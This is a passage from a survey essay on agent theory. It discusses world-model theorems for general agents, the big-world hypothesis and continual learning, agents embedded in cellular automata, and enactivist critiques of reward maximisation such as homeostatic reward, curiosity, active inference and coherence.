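The theorem also assumes one fixed set of preferences throughout. Suchman observed that people can discover what they intend through other people's responses, which makes this assumption doubtful for some goals. Someone may start cooking with whatever is in the fridge, taste it halfway through and only then decide to make soup. If tasting the food helped to form that preference, describing the cook as having always preferred histories that ended in soup would attribute a goal to them that they did not have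 at the start.

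## Worlds too large for the agent, 2018 to the present

An agent has to know something about the world to achieve any goal, though it might need to know far less than an MDP specifies. Brooks's robots, for example, got around an office without a central map. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived interest in world models by training a program to dodge fireballs in a video game entirely inside a simulation it had learned. Researchers have since proved several theorems about how much of the world a successful agent must model. Others have studied what an agent should do when the world is too large for it to model more than a small part.

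### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. Their agent sees the full state and receives a goal. The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order, or let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

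The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability P.

Someone who can set the agent goals and watch its first move can work out these probabilities. Suppose we want to know how often a clean kitchen becomes dirty when the robot leaves it alone. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. Both require it to leave a clean kitchen alone ten times, wiping up in between when necessary. The first succeeds if the kitchen gets dirty at most r of those times, and the second if it gets dirty more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first action, either wiping for "at most r" or leaving the kitchen alone for "more than r".

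If the true probability is 0.5, the kitchen has a 38% chance of getting dirty at most four times and a 62% chance of getting dirty at most five times. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than r" for every r up to 4, then switches. If the true probability were 0.3, it would switch at 3 instead. The switching point gives us an estimate of the probability, and goals with more trials give a closer one. An agent that isn't optimal may switch too early or too late, so the margin of error depends on δ as well as n:

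|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the margin is about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on every goal of depth 10,001 must contain a model accurate to about 0.022.

The agent can still miss rare events. If a pan catches fire once in a thousand steps, the error margin at a depth of 101 is about 0.005 for the agent with a δ of 0.1. That is almost five times the probability of a fire, so the agent might know nothing about fires.

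Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. To have a clean kitchen at the next step, the robot only has to know that wiping is more likely to work than leaving the kitchen alone, not how much more likely. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, can't be used to usefully narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

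They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that the method does not require the agent to be competent at every goal.

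### What the goals assume

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that these goals are unnatural, and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. They have a point, because a robot that always makes the better bet on how often a kitchen gets dirty obviously has information about how often it does. A household robot could be very useful without being able to make such bets.

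*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) partly answers this objection by showing that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between a run of one outcome and a run of the other. Suppose a robot would rather bet on the kitchen staying clean seven times in a row than on it getting dirty the next time, but would not make the same choice if the run were eight. If the robot is optimal, these two choices alone imply that the probability of getting dirty is between about 18.8% and 20.3%. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

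Cifuentes also extended the original result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. Under the second extension, even a robot with no sensors could be optimal at the ten-trial goals. It would make the right opening bet and then act at random until it had left a clean kitchen alone ten times, without ever knowing whether it had won. This works because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slowness were penalised.

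The result also depends on the goals being about the real state of the kitchen. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, a robot that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the kitchen. Pengi, a situated agent, had aims concerning "the-bee-I-am-attacking", and an agent with such aims may need to know only what affects its perceptions.

Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows what the model contains. A table that listed the right move for every goal and history would contain the model too. Their result is still stronger than Savage's theorem, which lets an observer infer probabilities from someone's consistent preferences, though those probabilities may be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so they can recover the environment's actual probabilities.

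### One reward and a few bits

Most reinforcement learning agents pursue a single reward. Harwood and colleagues calculated that the best policy for one reward reveals n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

The proof starts from the number of possible policies, which is mⁿ if a policy picks one of m actions in each of n states. Before learning anything, an observer treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state of any environment produces another environment, whose best policy is the old one with those two actions swapped. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties between policies are so rare that they make no difference. Learning which policy is optimal thus narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were, which amounts to log₂(mⁿ)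 = n log₂ m bits of information.

With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so the best one carries 3 bits. To describe the environment, we need the probabilities of three next states for each of the six combinations of state and action. Since each set of three adds up to 1, two of them are free to vary, which makes 12 free parameters in all. In general, there are nm(n − 1):

| States | Actions | Bits in the optimal policy | Free parameters of the environment |
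|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 46 | 1,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | about 2 trillion |

A parameter can hold many bits, so the gap is wider than the table shows. Writing 12 probabilities to the nearest hundredth takes about 80 bits. With a million states, the optimal policy would fit in 125 kilobytes, while the transition probabilities would take about two terabytes even at one byte each.

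The result holds whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts them or averages them over time. But it assumes that the agent sees the full state, has no memory, never randomises and is exactly optimal. It also assumes that the reward differs between at least two states and depends only on the state. The kitchen robot's penalty for wiping violates the last assumption because it depends on the robot's action. If the penalty were 20, never wiping would be best in every possible two-state kitchen, so we could infer nothing about the kitchen from seeing that the robot never wipes.

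Harwood and colleagues describe n log₂ m as a lower bound on the world model that an optimal agent needs. It is also an upper bound on how much an observer learns, on average, from being told the optimal policy. An observer who already thinks some policies are more likely to be optimal than others learns less. This is the case in real environments, where, for example, wiping usually makes things cleaner. The figure is also an average over possible worlds, and an agent in a particular world may need much less. If the best policy is "always take the first action", an agent can store it as easily for a million states as for three.

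### Looking again

These theorems qualify Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, but they don't refute it. Brooks objected mainly to storing where things are, since a robot can look again. The agents in the main theorems see the full state at every step, so they can follow his advice perfectly, but they must still contain information about how the world will respond to their actions.

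Harwood and colleagues' figures suggest that a robot that only wanders around an office without hitting anything needs little of this information. Richens and colleagues' theorem counts against a more ambitious claim they attribute to Brooks, that all intelligent behaviour could emerge without the robot having to learn explicit representations of the world. On their account, an agent that can achieve many different long-term goals has learned a model, whether or not its designers wanted one. But that model may be only implicit in the agent's policy. Brooks objected to the explicit models that designers built into their robots, and Harwood and colleagues point out that his argument leaves room for implicit ones.

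### The beliefs of a thermostat

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to prove much more, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator could meet that condition by responding identically to every state, which would be poor evidence that it models the system.

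*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original good regulator theorem with one about the beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 23 degrees and on at 20. If it starts with the heater on at 20 degrees, the heater will be on only at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and off only at 21, 22 or 23. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 23.

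These beliefs also change in a reasonable way. Someone who believed the room was between 20 and 22 degrees, and knew the heater was on, would expect it to be between 21 and 23 at the next step. If the sensor then registered 23, they could conclude that it was exactly 23. The thermostat instead switches to "off", which stands for the belief that the room is between 21 and 23. This belief is less precise but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting.

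They proved that such an interpretation always exists for deterministic agents and environments. If an agent can keep things within acceptable limits forever from some starting point, an observer can treat it as having beliefs about its environment, updating them correctly, and acting in ways that it believes will maintain the limits. The limits can apply to the agent's own body instead of its surroundings, so an animal that keeps its body temperature steady can count as having a model of the weather.

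But the model may be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop because it keeps a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. The same is true of the machine with no off switch that wiped the kitchen at every step. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues mention a detective who rules out suspects one by one. The beliefs an observer would attribute to the detective change with each clue and reflect what the detective actually knows.

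The observer also decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which interpretation to use. Virgo and colleagues accept that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Their theorem therefore captures behaviour only in the weak sense of redescribing it, much as a suitable reward can make any policy optimal. The theorem also shows why a robot that seems to work without a model doesn't refute the claim that successful agents have one, since nothing could refute that claim if a trivial enough model counts.

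### When the model doesn't fit

Richens and colleagues conclude that if doing well at many long-term goals requires an accurate world model, an agent can be general only where it can learn one. In a world too complicated to model, they expect an agent will have to keep learning as it acts. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is in this position because she is smaller than her world.

Reinforcement learning researchers reached a similar view from a more practical direction. Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, gave a talk in March 2023 on what he called the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Javed and Sutton published a paper on the hypothesis in 2024. Faster computers will not necessarily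 solve the problem, because the world includes other computers and becomes more complex as they improve.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of a small agent in a big world to explain why agents should keep learning. A robot in a student kitchen illustrates this. It can store only one number, its estimate of how often a clean counter becomes dirty when left alone. The true rate is 50% during term and 10% during vacations, and each period lasts 100 steps. If the robot learns the long-run average of 30% and stops, its estimate is always wrong by 20 percentage points, an average squared error of 0.04. If it instead keeps moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the error falls to about 0.017, even though the estimate is noisy and lags behind each change.

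A larger robot could store both numbers, look at a calendar and stop learning, so whether an agent should keep learning can depend on its size as well as on the world.

The argument for continual learning also assumes that the recent past predicts the near future better than the distant past does. Many real environments are probably like this, but a world can be too large for the agent without having this property. If term and vacation alternated at random from one step to the next, recent outcomes would not help predict the next one. The robot that kept learning would then have an error of about 0.051, while the one that stopped would still have an error of 0.04.

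### Agents that never finish

Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep learning. In 2023 David Abel and five colleagues defined a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on which agents are compared. The student kitchen is a continual problem if the comparison includes only robots that can store a single number, but not if it also includes robots with a calendar.

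Textbook reinforcement learning usually treats learning as something that ends. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* traces this habit to the MDP. Every standard MDP has at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise or change, so researchers look for algorithms that find one. An agent learning backgammon, for example, plays a vast number of games, becomes an excellent player and stops learning. Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, who wrote the paper, want researchers to study learning as endless adaptation as well. They admit that this leaves awkward questions, such as how to measure an agent's progress when it has no optimal policy to approach.

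Their other main complaint is that researchers have concentrated on environments and neglected agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't qualify, because it is only one way an agent might work. Without such a model, the field has no general mathematical way to describe where an agent ends, what difference its body makes or how its limited resources affect it. If there were such a model, agents that solve MDPs would be a special case in a broader science of agents.

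These criticisms apply more to what researchers choose to study than to reward maximisation itself. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines an agent's goal as trying to get more reward, not as reaching the maximum. An agent that keeps learning, such as a Q-learner, can still have a fixed policy that depends on its history. A language model can likewise adapt to a conversation without changing its stored parameters, because its output depends on the conversation so far. The reward-maximisation model can describe such agents, but "optimal" must then mean the best that an agent of a given size could do.

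### An agent made of cells

Researchers usually make an agent small by setting a fixed limit on its memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) find such limits arbitrary and point out that they get in the way of making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They wanted the world to be too big for the agent however large the agent became, so they put the agent inside the world.

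Their world must be able to carry out any computation, and the same local rule must apply everywhere in it. Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are either black or white. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the Game of Life can imitate any computer. An agent in such a world is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Some cells hold its input, some hold its output, and others hold its internal state, while the world's rule does all its computing.

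This agent resembles the pattern of bits that Orseau and Ring placed inside its world, but they gave up inputs and outputs altogether. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that one can recover inputs and outputs if, over some number of steps k, the only outside cells that affect the agent's internal state are its input cells. The agent then faces a POMDP with a countably infinite set of states (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end), and it behaves exactly like a policy with a memory.

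The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent's internal state occupies a square of ten by ten cells in the Game of Life. The cells outside the square that can affect it within one step form a ring of 44, and those that can affect it within two steps form a band of 96. If the input cells cover only one side, like a camera, anything that hits the agent from behind breaks the condition. The condition would hold if we counted the whole band as input, but then an anvil crushing the agent would count as an observation, and the behaviour of the remains would count as the agent's policy.

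The proof therefore supports the usual picture of an agent separate from its environment as long as nothing affects the agent's internals except through its senses, which is roughly Orseau's condition of an unbreakable skull. If the agent breaks, the POMDP still describes what happens, but calling the result a policy no longer explains much.

Being made of cells also limits the agent in ways that do not apply to AIXI. An agent with ten on-off cells for its internal state has only 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must start to repeat within 1,024 steps. The agent may also need several of the world's time steps to complete one of its own, and it cannot see details as small as the cells that make it up.

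### A score for staying adaptable

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting. They call it interactivity and define it with K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. An agent that outputs only zeros scores almost nothing, because a very short program can produce its future behaviour. If it outputs 1,000 coin tosses, the shortest program that produces them is about 1,000 bits long, but knowing the past doesn't shorten it, so the agent still scores almost nothing. To score well, its future behaviour must be complicated but follow from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the agent's capacity limits its highest possible score, and that this score rises with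 capacity.

They call the idea that interactivity measures adaptability a thesis and acknowledge that it is speculative. A simple case counts against it. A machine that endlessly repeats the same random-looking loop of 1,000 bits learns nothing. Yet it scores nearly 1,000, because its next 1,000 bits are complicated but could be copied from a record of its past. Its internal state keeps changing because it has to track its place in the loop. The proof that an automaton must keep learning to score well treats a changing internal state as learning, and this machine shows that definition is too broad.

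No program can compute K in general, so the agent in their experiment used an approximation that deals with the loop better. The agent has a predictor, which forecasts a discounted sum of its own future behaviour. The approximate score compares two copies of the predictor over the next few steps, one frozen and one that keeps learning:

score = sum of (frozen copy's error² − learning copy's error²)

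A loop that the predictor had already learned would earn no reward, because both copies would predict it equally well. The agent has to keep finding behaviour that it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict.

Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent with this objective is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Kumar and colleagues had proposed both as conditions for a good simulation of a big world. But the second result follows largely from how the score is defined. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The proof shows that a designer can write an objective that requires endless learning, but not that an ordinary goal, such as keeping a kitchen clean, requires it.

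### Networks that predict themselves

In the experiment, the agent had no external environment and observed only its own actions. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers. The policy, a neural network, took the last action as input and produced the next one. At every step, the agent simulated its next ten actions, calculated the score and adjusted the policy to raise it. It then took one real action and updated the predictor.

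Lewandowski and colleagues compared standard deep networks with linear ones. A standard deep network alternates between multiplying its inputs by adjustable weights and applying a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear network omits this function. However many layers it has, it can compute only what a single layer could, so one might expect it to do worse.

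The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions lost any predictable pattern. The linear network kept its score up by producing actions that rose and fell in a wave that kept changing shape. A fixed predictor could follow the wave briefly, but only one that kept learning could follow it for long. Making the linear network deeper raised its score a lot, and making it wider raised it slightly.

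This fits earlier evidence that ordinary deep networks can lose their ability to learn when they train for a long time on changing data. But the test was narrow. The networks had at most four layers and looked only ten steps ahead. Adjusting the policy meant calculating how each change would affect the predictor's own learning. This can make training unstable, which Lewandowski and colleagues say could explain part of the difference. The predictor was also linear in both cases, which may have favoured a linear policy.

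The experiment showed that an agent can be too small to master even a stream of experience that it produces entirely on its own. It did not test an embedded agent in a big world, because it contained no world beyond the agent's own actions. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a high score could also learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including whatever earns the most reward. To test this, they would have to give the agent an outside environment with its own reward, and either a learned model of that environment or another way to estimate the score.

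## The enactive objection, 1991 to the present

The agent in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment received no reward from outside, but it still pursued a score that its designers had written. Nobody gave a bacterium the task of finding sugar, yet it can succeed or fail at this, because without food it falls apart. Supporters of the enactive approach think standards of success come from this need to survive. They argue that an agent with a reward function has only the standards that someone else gave it. This objection still applies when cloths, cooks and batteries are added to the state.

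The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the term "enaction" to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They defined cognition as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Structural coupling is the repeated interaction through which a creature and its surroundings shape each other.

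### What a cell has at stake

Varela's simplest example of an agent was a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe how later work broadened this idea into a notion of autonomy. In an autonomous system, every process depends on others in the system and helps to keep them going. The system is also precarious, which means it runs down unless it keeps rebuilding itself.

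Things in the surroundings therefore matter to the cell. Sugar is food only for something that can live on it, and acid is a threat only to something that can die from it. Enactive theorists call this sense-making. They think of affordances similarly, as possibilities that stand out because of a creature's body and needs. Khetarpal and colleagues' definition left out needs, so the coffee machine in their example afforded coffee even when drinking it would be unwise.

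In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) found a gap in this account. Autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies if its sugar falls below 20 units. One cell has 50 units and is losing them fast, and another has 30 and is gaining. Both are alive, so by autopoiesis alone the first is doing no worse than the second. Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to register that it is heading towards the limit and act to turn back.

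A reward-maximisation model can also produce these grades. Suppose each cell receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, with a discount of 0.9. If the first cell has a 90% chance of surviving each step and the second a 99% chance, the Bellman equation gives them values of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2. The values differ by degree, even though the reward depends only on whether the cell is alive. But the theorist did the calculation, whereas Di Paolo's cell has to detect the danger and respond to it.

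### Whose world it is

In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) says that the "world" a creature "brings forth" is its surroundings as they show up for it, with some things in the foreground and others in the background, rather than the universe that physicists describe. Without this distinction, the claim sounds like a denial that anything exists without the creature. Thompson is replying to the philosopher Alva Noë, who has an enactive theory of his own but resisted the claim for years on the ground that we make experience, not the world. Creatures also change their surroundings physically, for example by building nests and dams.

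The list of states in an MDP is also a world in this sense, because it contains only the distinctions that matter for some purpose. Enactivists object that the designer, rather than the agent, brought it forth.

Thompson also argues that perceivers help to make the patterns they perceive. James Gibson, who introduced the concept of affordances, held that these patterns were already in the light and that moving about revealed them. Thompson prefers a theory on which a line counts as straight because the stimulation stays the same as the eye moves along it. He cites experiments in which people judged depth and shape differently when they moved themselves than when they were moved passively through the same views. This is good evidence that action affects perception, but it is compatible with a POMDP, because an agent updating its belief state uses its knowledge of what it has just done, which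 someone moved passively lacks.

### Rewards from hunger and thirst

The most direct reply to the enactive objection is to compute the reward from the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat an animal's internal state as a list of quantities h, such as its temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value h*, its setpoint. The animal's drive D measures how far it is from all its setpoints:

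D = [Σ |h* − h|ⁿ]^(1/m)

The sum covers all the quantities, and n and m are constants. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D.

If n is 4, m is 2 and food is the only need, D is the square of the shortage. One unit of food is then worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is four units short and 4 − 1 = 3 to one that is two units short. An animal with no shortage gets −1 for overeating. If the animal that is two units short of food is also three units short of water, the same food is worth only about 0.8. Real animals likewise work harder for food when they are hungrier, and one strong need can suppress their interest in satisfying another.

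Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward also keeps the animal as close as possible to its setpoints. If D₀ is the starting drive and γ the discount, then

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

so raising the left side means lowering the total drive. The proof needs γ to be below 1. Suppose an animal's drive starts at 4 and it can either eat now, which takes the drive to 0, or let it rise to 9 before eating. Without discounting, both courses earn 4, because the animal recovers later whatever it loses first. With a discount of 0.9, eating now still earns 4, but waiting earns −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1.

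The theory also covers preparation for needs that have not yet arisen. In one experiment, animals were given a distinctive cue each day and then injected with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced its total deviation from normal temperature.

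This is a substantial answer to the charge that rewards have nothing to do with an agent's needs. But death is harder to model, because the proof compares only courses that end at the setpoint. Suppose death means a reward of 0 from then on, as in Martin and colleagues' analysis of AIXI. An animal with no unmet needs has a D₀ of 0, so by the equation its total reward can never be positive. The total becomes negative as soon as the animal gets hungry, so it would do better to die painlessly. A modeller can avoid this by counting a dead body as permanently far from its setpoints, but then the modeller has simply stipulated that death is bad, whereas the enactive approach takes the badness of death as the source of every other standard.

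Keramati and Gutkin also simulated 100,000 animals that started 30 units from their setpoint and learned by trial and error. All stayed within 61 units of the setpoint over 1,500 trials. However, the simulation had no lethal limit, and a limit of 60 units would have killed at least one animal.

The theory also needs to explain where the setpoints come from. Keramati and Gutkin attribute them, along with the parameters n and m, to evolution. They do not know how to extend the theory to rewards such as companionship or novelty, which have no obvious setpoint.

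### Curiosity as a reward

Intrinsic motivation methods specialise in novelty. They have a program reward itself for exploring or for acquiring skills. A common version rewards learning progress. If a robot's error in predicting where dirt will appear falls from 40% to 30%, it receives a reward of 0.1. Once its predictions stop improving, it receives nothing and has a reason to look elsewhere.

Hamidi and Deacon object that this replaces one human-designed objective with another. The robot's designers decided that learning was worth pursuing, even though the robot generates the signal itself and may choose goals they never considered. The robot would probably learn to recharge its battery, but it would do so in order to keep learning. On the enactive view, by contrast, an animal's curiosity has a purpose because the animal has to keep itself alive.

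### The dark room

In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, agents do not need a separate reward. An agent has a model that gives a probability p to each thing it might sense, and it acts to keep its long-run surprise low, where surprise is −ln p. The well-known objection is that such an agent should shut itself in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated the objection.

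Defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the model includes innate expectations, such as not being short of sugar or water, so most agents would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising.

For example, suppose a creature's model assigns probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. In the dark room it is always hungry, so its surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, at every step. Outside, it is fed 80% of the time, and its surprise averages about 0.54. To minimise surprise, it should go outside. If we swap the two probabilities, it should stay in the dark room, even though it will starve there.

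The reply solves the dark-room problem by writing the creature's preferences into its expectations. The probabilities then function as a reward rather than a forecast, since a starving creature that expects to be fed is wrong about its situation. Keramati and Gutkin make this connection exact by proposing that the probability p is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, so that surprise equals drive plus a constant. The question of who or what set the preferences therefore applies to active inference as well as to homeostatic rewards.

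Thompson also objects to the related view that we experience only the contents of our brain's predictive model. If that were so, he argues, the brain would be just another item in the model, and the theory would no longer include the physical organ it started from. This argument is effective against that view of experience but not against the mathematics, which a defender can use while holding that we perceive the world by means of the model rather than perceiving the model itself.

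### A concession from reinforcement learning

Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, has since accepted much of the enactive objection. Rafiee and Sutton ask of each kind of AI whether the agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses are its own. A thermostat-like controller can measure its current distance from its target. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate an action by all its consequences, which they count as a real step towards the enactive idea. But someone else still writes the reward function, so in their words evaluation "remains externally specified". They think intrinsic motivation and active inference make the standards less rigid without making them the agent's own.

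This does not contradict the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can express a goal, not where the goal came from. Enactivists think the origin matters, even though no animal chose its own needs, because of what happens after a failure. A cell that fails to feed itself stops existing, whereas a robot that lets its battery run flat still exists and can be recharged.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They suggest it could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned, but they do not turn any of these ideas into a working method.

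### What drives the tidying

Harutyunyan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, go further and argue that reward maximisation needs a second principle. They start from the Markov property. An agent whose state has this property only has to choose good actions, but when the state lacks it, some actions also change what the agent can tell apart. Kirsh's examples of people arranging their workspaces involve such actions, as does a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, finds his way to a museum by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries.

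A POMDP can describe Otto, but Harutyunyan and colleagues reject its assumption that a complete Markov state exists "out there" for the agent to estimate. They think the agent and its surroundings produce the state together, much as creatures bring forth their worlds in Thompson's account.

They then separate two questions about a person who tidies a workbench. The first is whether tidying ends up maximising reward, and they accept that it may and should. The second is whether maximising reward drives the person to tidy, and they answer no. In their view, tidying makes successful reward-seeking possible, so it cannot simply be a product of reward-seeking.

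The distinction is sound, but their evidence for the second answer is weaker. They argue that such habits are hard to learn from delayed rewards, and that engineers routinely add extra training objectives to help programs form useful representations. This shows that learning from reward alone can be slow and unreliable, but reward could still play a part in driving the habit, since people may keep tidying because it was rewarding in the past, whatever they have in mind as they do it. Harutyunyan and colleagues also cite master Tetris players who make redundant turns, but in Destefano and colleagues' tournament records the best players had almost stopped making them.

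### Features and weights with a phase

Their second principle is coherence, a good fit between the agent and its environment. To express it, they start from a standard way of estimating the value of an action a:

Q(φ, a) = φ · wₐ

The features φ are numbers that describe how the environment appears, and the weights wₐ determine how much each feature counts towards the value of the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the features as the outside and the weights as the inside, and make both complex numbers. A complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase. For one feature and one weight, with phases θ_φ and θ_w, the product is

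w*φ = |w| |φ| [cos(θ_φ − θ_w) + i sin(θ_φ − θ_w)]

where w* is w with its phase reversed and i is the square root of −1. The first term in the brackets gives the real part of the value, and the second gives the imaginary part. If the weight has size 2 and the feature size 3, the result depends on the angle between them:

| Difference in phase | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
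| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |

Coherence means the phases line up. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the imaginary part as the agent's confusion. An agent can raise the real part by making progress towards its goal or by clearing up confusion, as when Otto reads the address. The researchers hope this will give tidying a value of its own, before any later reward arrives.

They offer no algorithm or experiment, and some of the mathematics is still rough. For the closest possible fit, they set w equal to φ* and say that the product becomes |w|². But setting w to φ* gives φ², which is −1 when φ is i. They would get |w|² by setting w equal to φ.

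### One more thing to maximise

Harutyunyan and colleagues do not want coherence to be an extra reward, because the agent would then trade it off against other rewards. But they also write that the agent is still interested in maximising real value. If w is a + bi and φ is c + di, the real part of their formula is ac + bd. An ordinary learner with two real features in place of each complex one would compute the same value.

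The proposal must also specify how value relates to reward. Suppose the robot turns its weight through 60° and its value rises from 3 to 6, while nothing in the kitchen changes. If value still predicts reward, the higher value is an error unless reward also rises, and coherence is worth pursuing only because it leads to reward. If value is no longer tied to reward, the robot can raise it by adjusting itself, which is uncomfortably close to using a delusion box.

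They say their agent differs from one that hides in a dark room because theirs gains by resolving confusion, so it must first encounter some. The formula does not yet capture this, since an agent that was never confused gets the same 6 as one that has just worked something out.

The imaginary part, ad − bc, is new, and a learning rule that used it might behave differently. Not every learning process maximises a quantity. When two programs learn by competing with each other, part of the change can be cyclical. Complex numbers also have no natural order, so an agent can't pick the largest, and Harutyunyan and colleagues regard this as an opportunity. But until they specify a rule, coherence still relies on maximisation, because the only part of it that determines what the agent should prefer is a real number that the agent should make as large as possible.

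### Evolution and what comes before it

Hamidi and Deacon look to evolution for an alternative. They were responding to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which called for treating learning as adaptation but did not define adaptation. On their account, adaptation involves two processes. One improves solutions to a known problem, as reward maximisation does. The other keeps producing new kinds of solution and discards only those that fail a minimal test, such as staying alive. They suggest that something similar may happen within one lifetime, as the brain copies, varies and selects patterns of activity, much as the immune system does with antibodies.

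A kitchen robot built this way might keep every cleaning routine that never runs the battery flat, and favour new routines that differ from the ones it already has. Most would be worse than constant wiping. But if the family started cooking at midnight, one of them might suit the new conditions at once. This is a good way to prepare for unforeseen changes, but the robot still depends on its designer, who chooses the test and the measure of difference.

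Hamidi and Deacon accept that evolution cannot be the final source of an agent's standards either. Rewards are explained by setpoints, and setpoints by evolution, but evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, so they turn to physics. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but only by using up the wax it depends on. Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes how two such self-defeating processes could preserve each other. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. If the first process makes the material for the second, a container forms around the reaction and keeps it from continuing unchecked, and the reaction can rebuild the container after damage.

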